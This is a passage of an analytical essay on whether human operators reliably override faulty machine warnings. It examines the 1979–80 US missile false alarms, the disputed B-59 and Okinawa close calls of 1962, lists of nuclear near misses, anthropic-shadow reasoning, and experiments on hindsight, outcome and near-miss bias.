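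A week earlier, on 28 May, SAC's display had shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds while the backup centre's showed 9,000, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter. Officers recognised an error and took no action. The public version of Hart and Goldwater's report omits this alarm, which according to the National Security Archive remained unknown until the release of Brown's memorandum.

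At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and seconds later 200. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Even so, within two minutes of the first warning, SAC's duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first warning, the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display, which had shown no missiles until then, showed 200 from submarines.

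The Pentagon duty officer convened a missile display conference. The display soon showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already hit their targets. The officer then raised the call to a threat assessment conference. In response, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed up for several hours. The president's airborne command post taxied into position in Washington but didn't take off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first report, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

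Officers told the Senate investigators that they rejected the data because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. Impossible details must also have helped, such as missiles shown as having landed when no one had noticed an impact. A fault that sent the same plausible attack to every screen would have been harder to reject.

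On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the error, and false missiles appeared again that afternoon. SAC's crews started their engines again, but this time officers handled the alarm in a missile display conference, as the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms. Investigators blamed the chip, although Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had not been able to make it fail again in tests. Podvig has pointed out that stray 2s also don't quite explain the warning of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or the display of six on 6 June.

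Sorting these cases by cause allows a rough comparison that the Senate totals hide. Of roughly 147 possible threats that began with something the sensors had really detected, two (1.4%) led to threat assessment conferences. The other two conferences began with false data from the computers. Only four such errors are known from the period (9 November, 28 May, 3 June and 6 June), so half of them led to a conference. The true share is probably lower, because officers may have dismissed other errors that nobody logged. Still, people seem to have been much better at dismissing familiar false alarms than unfamiliar ones.

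### Did the human part work?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the electronics had failed but "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction". They denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war and considered SAC's engine starts prudent, since bombers have only a few minutes to escape an attack. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, gave Carter a further reason for the engine starts. SAC had kept armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, and it could now leave them on the ground only if crews reacted to every warning, however unlikely.

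Podvig judged the same events much more harshly in 2023, concluding from the June alarms that a human in the loop guarantees very little, because the officers had sensor data showing no attack and still gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. In his reconstruction, NORAD reported "all clear" about three minutes into the 3 June alarm and called the data false about 12 minutes later. The Pentagon convened the threat assessment conference nine minutes after that. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation too generous and sees no good reason why the officers couldn't have ended the incident much earlier. He is even more critical of SAC for sending crews to their aircraft on 6 June, when everyone knew the system was producing errors, and for keeping them there for 13 minutes after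 the conference ended.

The two readings mostly concern different decisions. The officers correctly overrode the computer about whether an attack was under way, but SAC's controller deferred to it about whether to start engines. Deferring had a defensible purpose and was easy to reverse, but it wasn't a case of human judgment catching a machine's mistake. Brown wrote that the right people recognised the June warnings as false within two or three minutes, so a slightly slower procedure would have kept the crews in their barracks. SAC later changed its procedure so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting the crews. This suggests that Podvig is right about the rules, even if the officers followed them properly.

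The officers' success also depended heavily on other machines. In November and June they rejected one display because the satellites and radars showed no attack. A computer could make that comparison too, and NORAD later added software to check that its outgoing messages matched the data behind them. The officers were clearly better than a system that would have acted on NORAD's messages alone, but they might not have been better than one with an automatic cross-check. We also can't say with confidence that any of these overrides prevented a disaster, because the people in a missile attack conference could also have seen that the sensors showed no attack.

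### The 3 a.m. phone call

The best-known story from this period doesn't appear in the Senate count. Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff, told it in a 1996 memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no missiles.

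Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and published it more than 15 years after the event. He blamed exercise tapes, which would date the call to November 1979, and the National Security Archive accepted that date in 2012. But a magazine account quoted in Chorus.fm's *World War Three, by Mistake* ties the call to the faulty chip, which would date it to June 1980, and puts the first report at 220 missiles. June fits the hour of the call better, and the displays that night did show 220 and 2,020 missiles. The Archive's 2020 update quotes Odom saying that he had monitored the conference call of 3 June and found it "eerie", but that doesn't show that he rang Brzezinski. Odom's memo about the October 1979 alarm shows that he could take such a call at four in the morning without waking Brzezinski.

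The story may be true, but its date and details are too uncertain to use it as evidence of how close a false alarm came to the president. If it is true, the official count has a weakness, because Brzezinski could have telephoned Carter to recommend retaliation and the table would still show no missile attack conference.

### Dismissing every warning

Suppose the officers had followed a rule of calling every warning a false alarm. From January 1979 to June 1980, the rule would have been right about all 147 possible threats, because the Soviet Union never attacked. Nobody would have started engines or launched aircraft in response, either. On this record the rule scores better than the officers' actual decisions, even though it would be unfit for a missile warning system because it would also dismiss a real attack.

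The record contains 147 chances to mistake a false alarm for an attack and none to dismiss a real attack. An officer who would recognise 99% of real attacks and an officer who would recognise none could have produced the same results. Praise for the "human part" therefore covers only its handling of false alarms, not its ability to recognise a real attack.

People at the time also worried that officers might mishandle a real attack. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had rejected the data on 3 June, and asked whether they could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. The officers' record of rejecting false alarms doesn't show whether they could have. The November alarm came closest to an unannounced test, since the officers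 faced a simulated mass attack without knowing it was simulated. But the simulation reached only the displays. In a real attack, the satellites and radars would also have reported missiles, and the alarm didn't show how the officers would have responded to those reports.

### What zero out of 147 can prove

Even for false alarms, a clean record proves less than it seems to. Let a wrongful escalation be a false alarm that reaches a missile attack conference, and let p be the chance that any one possible threat leads to it. The chance of seeing no wrongful escalation in 147 events is then (1 − p)¹⁴⁷. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, we set this chance to 5%:

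(1 − p)¹⁴⁷ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/147 ≈ 0.02

Under the statistical rule of three, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about 3/n after zero events in n trials. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) The officers wrongly escalated none of the 147 possible threats in 18 months, so their record is compatible with a wrongful escalation rate of up to about 2%. At 98 possible threats a year, that is about two wrongful escalations a year.

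Two a year is an upper limit, and the true rate was very probably lower. Hart and Goldwater report that no missile attack conference had ever taken place, so the clean record was longer than their 18 months. A longer record lowers the limit only slowly, because the number of events cancels out and the yearly limit is three divided by the number of years observed. Ten clean years would lower it to about one wrongful escalation every three years, and lowering it to one a century would take 300 clean years. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that a wrongful escalation could have started a war that left nobody to record it.

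The calculation also assumes that the events are independent and equally likely to go wrong, and neither is quite true. The alarms of 3 and 6 June had the same cause, and the officers handled the later one faster because they remembered the earlier one. Experience could also have made them careless. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

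The assumption of equal chances is the weaker of the two. Most of the 147 detections were probably easy to dismiss, and including easy cases lowers the limit without telling us much about hard ones. If only the four alarms that reached a threat assessment conference were hard, the relevant record is that none of four reached the president. Solving (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05 then gives a limit of 53%, so these four cases alone can't rule out that half of all hard alarms would have reached the president.

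The rate of false alerts also depends on the period examined. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that a computer mistake on 21 June 1978 had led to the third threat assessment conference of that year. That made three in under six months, compared with four in the 18 months that the senators examined. Any limit calculated from those 18 months applies only to similar conditions. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the same false alerts could have been far more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

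## Two disputed rescues of 1962 and the lists of nuclear close calls

The Cuban missile crisis was the kind of crisis Sagan had in mind. Two of the stories people tell alongside Petrov's come from its last weekend, 27 and 28 October 1962. In one, the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov stopped a submarine captain from firing a nuclear torpedo. In the other, an American captain on Okinawa refused an order to launch nuclear missiles.

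Neither story is an override as defined earlier, because neither man overruled a machine. Arkhipov is supposed to have talked another officer out of a decision, and the American disbelieved an order from a major. People still list both stories with Petrov's. The Intercept's *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015) calls the American a hero on a par with Arkhipov and Petrov, if the story is true. When people cite such a list to support human control over machines, part of their evidence is about whether people will question one another.

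### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines left for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships and aircraft tracked one of them, B-59, until its batteries were nearly flat, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. The best-known account of what followed is *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, by the leader of the radio-intercept team on board. According to Orlov, the temperature had passed 45 degrees and men were fainting when the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper, shouted that the war might already have started, and ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo.

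In the popular version, Arkhipov then refused his consent. Orlov, however, recalled that Savitsky "was able to rein in his wrath" and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. Orlov doesn't report what either of them advised.

Arkhipov spoke publicly about the voyage once, at a Moscow conference. In *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997), he denounced the newspaper article that had revealed the story two years earlier, and placed the danger at a different moment, after B-59 had surfaced. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and fired their cannon. Arkhipov said a captain might have ordered an emergency dive by instinct, and once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or past it. In his telling, a searchlight prevented this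 by blinding the men on the bridge so badly that the captain could not give any order. By the time he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing to one side. Arkhipov did not mention a nuclear torpedo on B-59 or anything he had done himself.

The National Security Archive (2022), which published the talk in English, reads it as implicit confirmation that the captain could have used the torpedo. The Archive's fuller version comes from a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade. Ketov said that Savitsky panicked on the tower and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but found the stairway blocked by a signals officer and his equipment. He said Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. But Ketov was not on B-59, and the Archive notes that none of the four men who confirm Savitsky's order witnessed the exchange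 on the tower.

There may have been two scares. Peace News, correcting an earlier article, draws on a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy that uses the memories of B-59's navigator, Viktor Mikhailov, and a torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko. Both say that Savitsky gave the order under water and changed his mind. Leonenko says he gave it again on the surface. The versions still conflict. The Archive says this second order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, but in Peace News's version, Arkhipov had to order Savitsky to stop preparations, and the crew then closed the tube doors.

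Documents have not settled the matter. In an interview for Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), the historian Sergey Radchenko called the evidence oral history and "not particularly convincing". Russia's defence ministry declassified more than 30 documents in May 2022, according to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*. Radchenko had hoped to find something about the incident in them, but they contained nothing. He added that this doesn't prove anything. The absence is weak evidence because the National Security Archive was still waiting in October 2022 for Russia to declassify its files on the submarine operation.

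The submarine commanders' draft report from December 1962 is more relevant because it covers the voyage itself, and it doesn't mention any incident on B-59 either. The Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep the story secret. They had an obvious motive, but the draft would also leave out an incident if none had happened.

Savitsky probably gave some order about the torpedo. Three men who were on board say so, though they said it decades later and may have influenced one another. The claim that Arkhipov prevented a launch is much less certain. Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive says two other officers would have had to confirm the order, so Maslennikov could have refused as well. The captain of a sister submarine, B-130, also talked of using his nuclear torpedo. An earlier National Security Archive posting describes a security officer warning him that he couldn't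 arm it without permission from headquarters.

Retellings soon left out this uncertainty. In 2002 the Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, told reporters that "the sound bite here is that a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Peace News quotes him as calling it "the lesson" that same year.

### The launch order on Okinawa

The Okinawa story has only one named witness, John Bordne, an airman at a launch site for the Mace B, a nuclear-armed cruise missile. *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015) gives his account at length. Early on 28 October, a major radioed a routine time check and weather report to the island's eight launch crews. A string of code followed, as usual, but this time every part matched the codes the crews held, which made it a valid order to launch 32 missiles.

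The senior officer on the shift, Captain William Bassett, was suspicious. US forces were at DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of alert, and he expected a launch order only at DEFCON 1. Three of his four missiles also had targets outside Russia, which made no sense to the crew. Bassett asked for the message again, hoping that someone would notice a mistake, but the major repeated the launch code. A lieutenant whose targets were all in Russia then told his crew to launch. Bassett ordered another officer at that site to send two armed men to shoot the lieutenant if he tried to launch without further authorisation. He then telephoned the major and asked him either to raise the alert level or to cancel the launch, and the major cancelled it.

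Bordne heard only Bassett's side of the telephone calls, so the part about the lieutenant is second-hand. Bassett died in 2011. Ota (2015), in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, found another veteran who confirmed Bordne's account anonymously, but the other Okinawa veterans he interviewed had no direct knowledge of a launch order. Bordne says there was an inquest and that the major faced a court martial, but he had searched for the records without success by the time Tovish's article appeared. Eight crews of seven men were on duty, so dozens of people should have known something. Bordne (2015) appealed for witnesses in May of that year through the website of a missile veterans' association.

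Several veterans rejected the story after it was publicized. Travis Tritten, a reporter for the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, wrote in an email to Joe Perkins, the association's director, that about six people had told him it was false (Perkins and Tritten, 2015). Perkins had asked the members most likely to know, and none believed it. The fact that they had never heard of it is weak evidence against it, because Bassett had sworn his crew to secrecy.

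The technical objections carry more weight. George Mindling worked on the same missiles in Germany and co-wrote a history of them. In *Near Nuclear Launch*, a rebuttal dated January 2016, Mindling (2025) found no record that Air Force units in the Pacific ever went to DEFCON 2. A former launch officer told him that Okinawa crews had no launch keys, received no codes mid-shift and did not know their targets. Because the bay doors weighed 100 tons, Mindling also disputes the claim that Bassett had the crews open one set slightly so that they could tip it fully open by hand if necessary.

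Not all of this is decisive. The launch officer arrived on Okinawa in 1965, and procedures may have changed by then. He thought only intercontinental missiles used launch keys, but Perkins recalled pouches and two keys from his own years on other tactical missile systems. The exact alert level hardly matters, since a launch order at DEFCON 3 would have looked even stranger. According to Mindling, however, the Mace missiles were on constant alert and crews could launch them at any DEFCON level. This is more damaging because, if true, it removes Bassett's main reason for doubting the order.

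The story also seems to have gained details over time. Mindling corresponded with Bordne around 2007 while researching his book, and left the incident out because he couldn't corroborate it. He had not heard about the armed men or the doors until Tovish's article. He accepts that something unusual may have happened on that shift, but suspects that fading memory explains the rest of the story.

Bruce Blair, who had served in a missile crew, found the account plausible. In a message printed with Tovish's article, he wrote that commanders had sent real launch orders by mistake on several occasions, including one in the early 1970s that he could personally vouch for. Such errors make it easier to believe that a wrong message went out on Okinawa, but they lend little support to the rest of Bordne's account. In the two cases Blair described, the code check failed, whereas Bordne said every code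 matched. Until someone finds a record of the court martial or a second witness willing to be named, Bassett's case does not belong in a count of rescues.

### How the lists are made

The most influential list of close calls is in another Chatham House report, *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), published a year before the Okinawa story. *Too Close for Comfort* lists 13 cases, from the Cuban crisis to a standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001–2002. The researchers used declassified documents, testimony and interviews to find cases in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of a misjudgment or misperception. The list leaves out accidents with bombs and the Berlin crisis of 1961, which the researchers thought was driven by deliberate hedging rather than misperception.

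This method can't give a rate. Lewis and colleagues say their cases may be the whole set or "only the visible part of a much larger iceberg". The list also depends on what governments disclose. Britain and the United States release more information about their near misses than other nuclear states do, and China does not appear on the list. The researchers also chose only cases that came close to nuclear use, so a reader can't tell how many similar moments passed without anyone coming close.

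Only three of the 13 entries began with false data from a warning system: the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, and Petrov's. In a fourth, from 1995, Russia mistook a real research rocket for a possible missile attack. The other nine concern crises, exercises, a spy and a coup.

Some details in the entries are also doubtful. Lewis and colleagues say each Soviet submarine carried three nuclear torpedoes, while the National Security Archive says each carried one. Lewis and colleagues also say Moscow never told the submarines about the American signalling charges, but according to Peace News, B-59 had received that message two days earlier. The second discrepancy affects how close the call was, because a captain who knew about the signals had less reason to think he was under attack.

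Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky and that individuals, "often in disobedience of protocol", prevented disaster. The French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais reached the opposite conclusion in *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), which examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been responsible and careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

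Although their titles suggest more disagreement, both sides think that people mostly behaved prudently. They disagree about whether this prudence was dependable. Tertrais treats it as a regular feature of how states handle these weapons. Lewis and colleagues think it depended on particular individuals, and ask how long a run of cautious decisions can last. To settle this, we would need to know what other people in the same positions would have done, and a list of incidents doesn't include that.

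Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist and one of the Chatham House authors, took the argument further in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017). He argues that scholars and officials grow overconfident when they treat a crisis that ended well as proof that it was under control. B-59's safety, for example, depended partly on a man with a signal lamp getting stuck in a stairway, if Ketov's and Leonenko's versions are right. In Arkhipov's version, a searchlight happened to stop the captain from speaking. Both were chance events that no navy could rely on happening again.

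Luck and disobedience can also make a crisis worse. The news report on Arkhipov's talk, reproduced by the National Security Archive, mentions two other acts of initiative from the same crisis. Sailors on the destroyer Beale resented their orders to use only practice charges, so they packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes that delayed the explosion until the grenades were next to B-59's hull. In Cuba, two Soviet generals had an American spy plane shot down on their own authority, and the American joint chiefs assumed that Moscow had ordered it. Both groups departed from their instructions and made the situation more dangerous, so anyone who counts Arkhipov's case in favour of human discretion should count these cases against it.

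### Disasters that would leave no historians

Lists of nuclear close calls are biased in another way that no archive could correct. If someone's failure to stop a launch had led to a war that ended civilisation, nobody would be left to list it. Compilers would therefore find only narrow escapes, even if people were bad at preventing wars.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a general form of this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), which is about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Scientists estimate the risk of these disasters from how often they happened in the past. Observers can only look back on a past that allowed them to exist, so the estimates will be too low for disasters that tend to kill everyone.

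Imagine 1,000 planets that each have a 20% chance of some catastrophe, which kills all observers 90% of the time. The catastrophe strikes 200 planets and leaves survivors on only 20 of them. Another 800 planets escape it altogether. Observers therefore exist on 820 planets, and only 20 of those, or 2.4%, have a catastrophe in their past. The true risk is 8.2 times as high. If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance that it kills every observer, the true risk exceeds the survivors' figure by a factor of

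(1 − PQ) / (1 − Q)

The factor depends heavily on Q. If the same catastrophe killed everyone only 10% of the time, the factor would be 1.09, hardly worth correcting for. This limits how far the argument applies to nuclear weapons. Lewis and colleagues cite research in which smoke from even a limited nuclear war puts up to two billion people at risk of starvation. A disaster on that scale would still leave billions of survivors, some of whom could study the record. A single torpedo that sank a destroyer and led to nothing more would certainly be on the lists. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and because the filter doesn't hide these smaller failures, their absence counts as ordinary evidence.

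The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that there is a bias even for disasters that would kill everyone. On his view, our survival is part of our evidence. A patient who wakes up after an operation can take this as a sign that the surgeon was competent, even though she could not have concluded the opposite if she had died. Similarly, a civilisation that has survived many dangers has some reason to think they were less deadly than it feared.

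To see what the two positions imply for rescues, suppose a historian knows of four alarms, all of which someone dismissed. The historian starts out thinking three explanations equally likely. In the first two, each alarm would have ended civilisation if nobody had dismissed it. In the third, other safeguards would have prevented that all four times. The numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Chance of surviving four alarms | Probability if survival tells us nothing | Probability if survival is evidence |
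|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly alarms, people stop 50% | 6% | 33% | 3% |
| Deadly alarms, people stop 99% | 96% | 33% | 47% |
| Harmless alarms | 100% | 33% | 49% |

Under the shadow argument, the probabilities stay at a third each, because anyone able to study the four alarms would find that all ended well, whichever explanation was true. The count of rescues would then give a minimum for how often people had faced such a choice, but would not measure how good they were at it. On Thomas's approach, survival makes it very unlikely that people succeed only half the time.

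This is good news about human judgment, but it doesn't increase the number of rescues. All four dismissals were rescues under the first two explanations, and none was under the third. The expected number of rescues therefore falls from 2.7 out of four to 2.0 when we count survival as evidence, because survival also makes it more likely that the alarms were harmless, in which case dismissing them made no difference.

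Thomas seems right about a single history like ours, where survival was not guaranteed. The shadow argument is stronger if there are many civilisations, because some would then survive to find a clean record even if the risk were high, and a person who reasons as a random member of those survivors learns little from being one. But neither approach can do much to show whether people were reliable, which gives a 96% chance of survival, or the alarms were harmless, which gives 100%. To tell these apart, a historian has to find out what would have happened after the wrong decision, as Podvig tried to do for Petrov's alarm. Nobody has done this in comparable detail for B-59, where it would mean finding out who else had to agree before the crew could fire the torpedo and how the Americans would have responded.

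## Experiments on how people judge near misses

Anyone trying to work out what might have happened on B-59 already knows that no war followed. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing the outcome changes people's judgment. In their experiments, they choose which ending, if any, each participant hears, and then compare the groups' answers.

### Knowing how it ended

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff tested about 370 students in Israel. They read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had really happened, and each group was given a different one. Only one outcome could be true, so three of these groups received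 false information.

| Outcome of the Gurkha campaign | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across all the events. In every one, students who were told that an outcome had happened judged it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its odds. The reported outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who were told that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those told that the Gurkhas had won.

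Raising an estimate after hearing the result isn't necessarily a mistake, since a British victory is some evidence that the British were stronger than the passage suggests. Fischhoff's other two experiments isolate the error better. In one, 80 students heard an outcome and had to answer as if they hadn't. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't heard it. In the other, 94 students had to guess how uninformed students had answered, and those who had heard an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. An investigator who reviews somebody else's override faces much the same task.

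FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. In 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The two failed studies, from 2024 and 2025, also looked at symptoms of depression.

Hindsight bias should make the danger in a successful override look smaller than it was. We know that Petrov's alarm was false, so the evidence against it seems stronger. If the odds double, as they did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment, someone who would have called the alarm a toss-up beforehand will later think the evidence favoured a false alarm by two to one. Petrov's decision then looks easier, and he gets less credit for it. After a harmful override, the same bias increases the blame, because people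 think anyone should have foreseen the harm.

Memory can shift in the same direction. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Petrov recalled thirty years later that the odds had been 50-50, which goes against this tendency and is a modest reason to believe him.

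### Judging a decision by its result

Hindsight bias distorts people's estimates of the probabilities a decision-maker faced. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether results also affect how people judge a decision when everyone knows the probabilities. In one scenario, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead with the operation.

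The operation seems worth the risk. Without it, the man can expect ten more years, in pain. If the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, he has a 92% chance of living about 15 more years, for an average of 13.8 years. This calculation doesn't depend on how his operation turns out.

Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the physician's decision to operate from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of medical cases like this one, the students rated the successful version 0.70 points higher on average. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they still showed the bias.

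In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart scenario online with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating from memory, as many of the original students said they had done. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. It was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count. This makes outcome bias the better established of the two effects.

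Outcome bias can also combine with the reporting filters described earlier. Suppose physicians make this decision for 100 patients, of whom 92 live and 8 die. If colleagues see every case and rate it as the students did, their average rating would be about 0.78. A court that hears only about the deaths would rate the same decision −0.05.

Baron and Hershey acknowledge that a bad result is some reason to suspect bad thinking when a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. They tried to rule this out in a later experiment by telling 29 participants that the physician had no further information. The ratings still favoured decisions that turned out well, though by only 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30. Reviewers of real overrides can rarely be sure that the operator had no further information. Judging an operator partly by results may therefore be reasonable when the operator left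 no notes, but it is much less reasonable when a full log exists.

Baron and Hershey's experiment with money comes closest to the problem of rescues. Forty participants read about a man who could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. He took the $200 and then learned what the gamble would have paid. Participants rated his decision 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300, again on the scale from −30 to 30. They knew that a fair roulette wheel had decided the gamble, so he could not have foreseen the result. Across four pairs of such cases, the result of the rejected option changed the ratings by about 5 points, roughly half as much as the money actually won or lost did.

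A rescuer similarly gets credit for preventing the harm that the rejected option would have caused. Baron and Hershey could not run this test on medical decisions, because people usually don't know how the other treatment would have turned out. In famous override stories, the storyteller supplies that outcome. Readers who are told that a confirmed alarm in 1983 would have started a war will probably think more highly of Petrov's reasoning than readers who are told that the generals would have caught the mistake, although his reasoning is the same in both versions.

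### Disasters that did not happen and disasters that almost did

Near misses end well, so outcome bias predicts that people will treat them as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this on students and on NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented failure. They rated the manager saved by luck about the same as the successful manager, but rated the manager whose mission failed significantly differently.

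In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The riskier choice could be sensible if people had learned from the near miss that failure was less likely than they had thought. But a near miss can also be evidence of greater danger, since it can reveal a flaw that happened to do no harm that time.

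In a later study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, summarized on Newswise, members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters decided how much flood insurance to buy. In both groups, people who had been through a near miss chose less insurance than those who had not, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that whether a near miss makes people more or less cautious depends on how they interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels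 of expertise.

If a chance arrangement of trees saves a house from a mudslide, the owner may conclude that the house is safe where it stands or that the next mudslide could destroy it. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first interpretation resilient and the second vulnerable. People are more likely to reach the vulnerable interpretation when they are given details about the harm the event nearly caused. Dillon thinks these interpretations mostly change how bad a disaster seems and have less effect on how likely it seems.

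The same override can make a system look resilient ("the operator caught it") or vulnerable ("the machine nearly killed people"). Hart and Goldwater's praise for the human part of the American warning system leans towards the first interpretation, as does much of the celebration of Petrov. The experiments suggest that such praise could make people too comfortable with a faulty machine, but it didn't stop NORAD from adding automatic checks after the 1980 alarms.

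Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear-cut. In July 1996, the forecast path of Hurricane Bertha led people in South Carolina to evacuate, but the storm hit North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied whether this false alarm made people ignore the warning when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. According to Dillon, they did not find this "cry wolf" effect, and the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

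Even in experiments, the effect doesn't always appear. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that near-losses changed the supply and demand for insurance when people had to anticipate what others in the market would do, but did not change how individuals valued it. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes the riskier choices to base-rate neglect, in which people give too much weight to the particular case and too little to how often such things go wrong. If that is right, showing people the total number of cases might help.

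### Who believes that it almost happened

Experts on world politics often disagree about whether an event was a near miss. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how they decide in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). In one study, experts tended to reject claims that history had almost gone differently when those claims threatened a theory they held. Tetlock called this the "I was not almost wrong" defence. In another study, experts whose forecasts had failed tended to accept such claims when they protected the forecast, which is the "I was almost right" defence. For example, someone who had expected communist hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could say that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Both defences were stronger among experts who preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions.

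Rejecting a claim because it conflicts with a well-supported theory can be reasonable. Someone with good evidence that a safeguard works should want more proof that it almost failed. But it is worrying when experts demand strong evidence for close calls that embarrass them and accept convenient ones on weak evidence. Because experts may do this, counting how many are on each side is a risky way to settle the dispute between Lewis and colleagues and Tertrais. People who argue for or against human control of machines may apply the same double standard.

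Imagining the alternatives in detail only partly solves the problem. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts about the Cuban missile crisis. The experts judged a violent ending more likely when they broke it down into specific scenarios than when they considered it as a single possibility. Breaking it down can correct for hindsight, but it can also overcorrect, because the probabilities people assign to a long list of vivid scenarios may add up to more than 100%. The single chain for Petrov's alarm can instead make the estimate too low.

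### Which overrides earn praise or blame

These experiments suggest how observers will react to different kinds of override. The predictions below are inferences, and most of the findings behind them concern decisions that involved no machine.

| Override | What observers learn | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue from a danger that people can picture | The machine was wrong and a disaster would have followed | Praise, even if the person was guessing |
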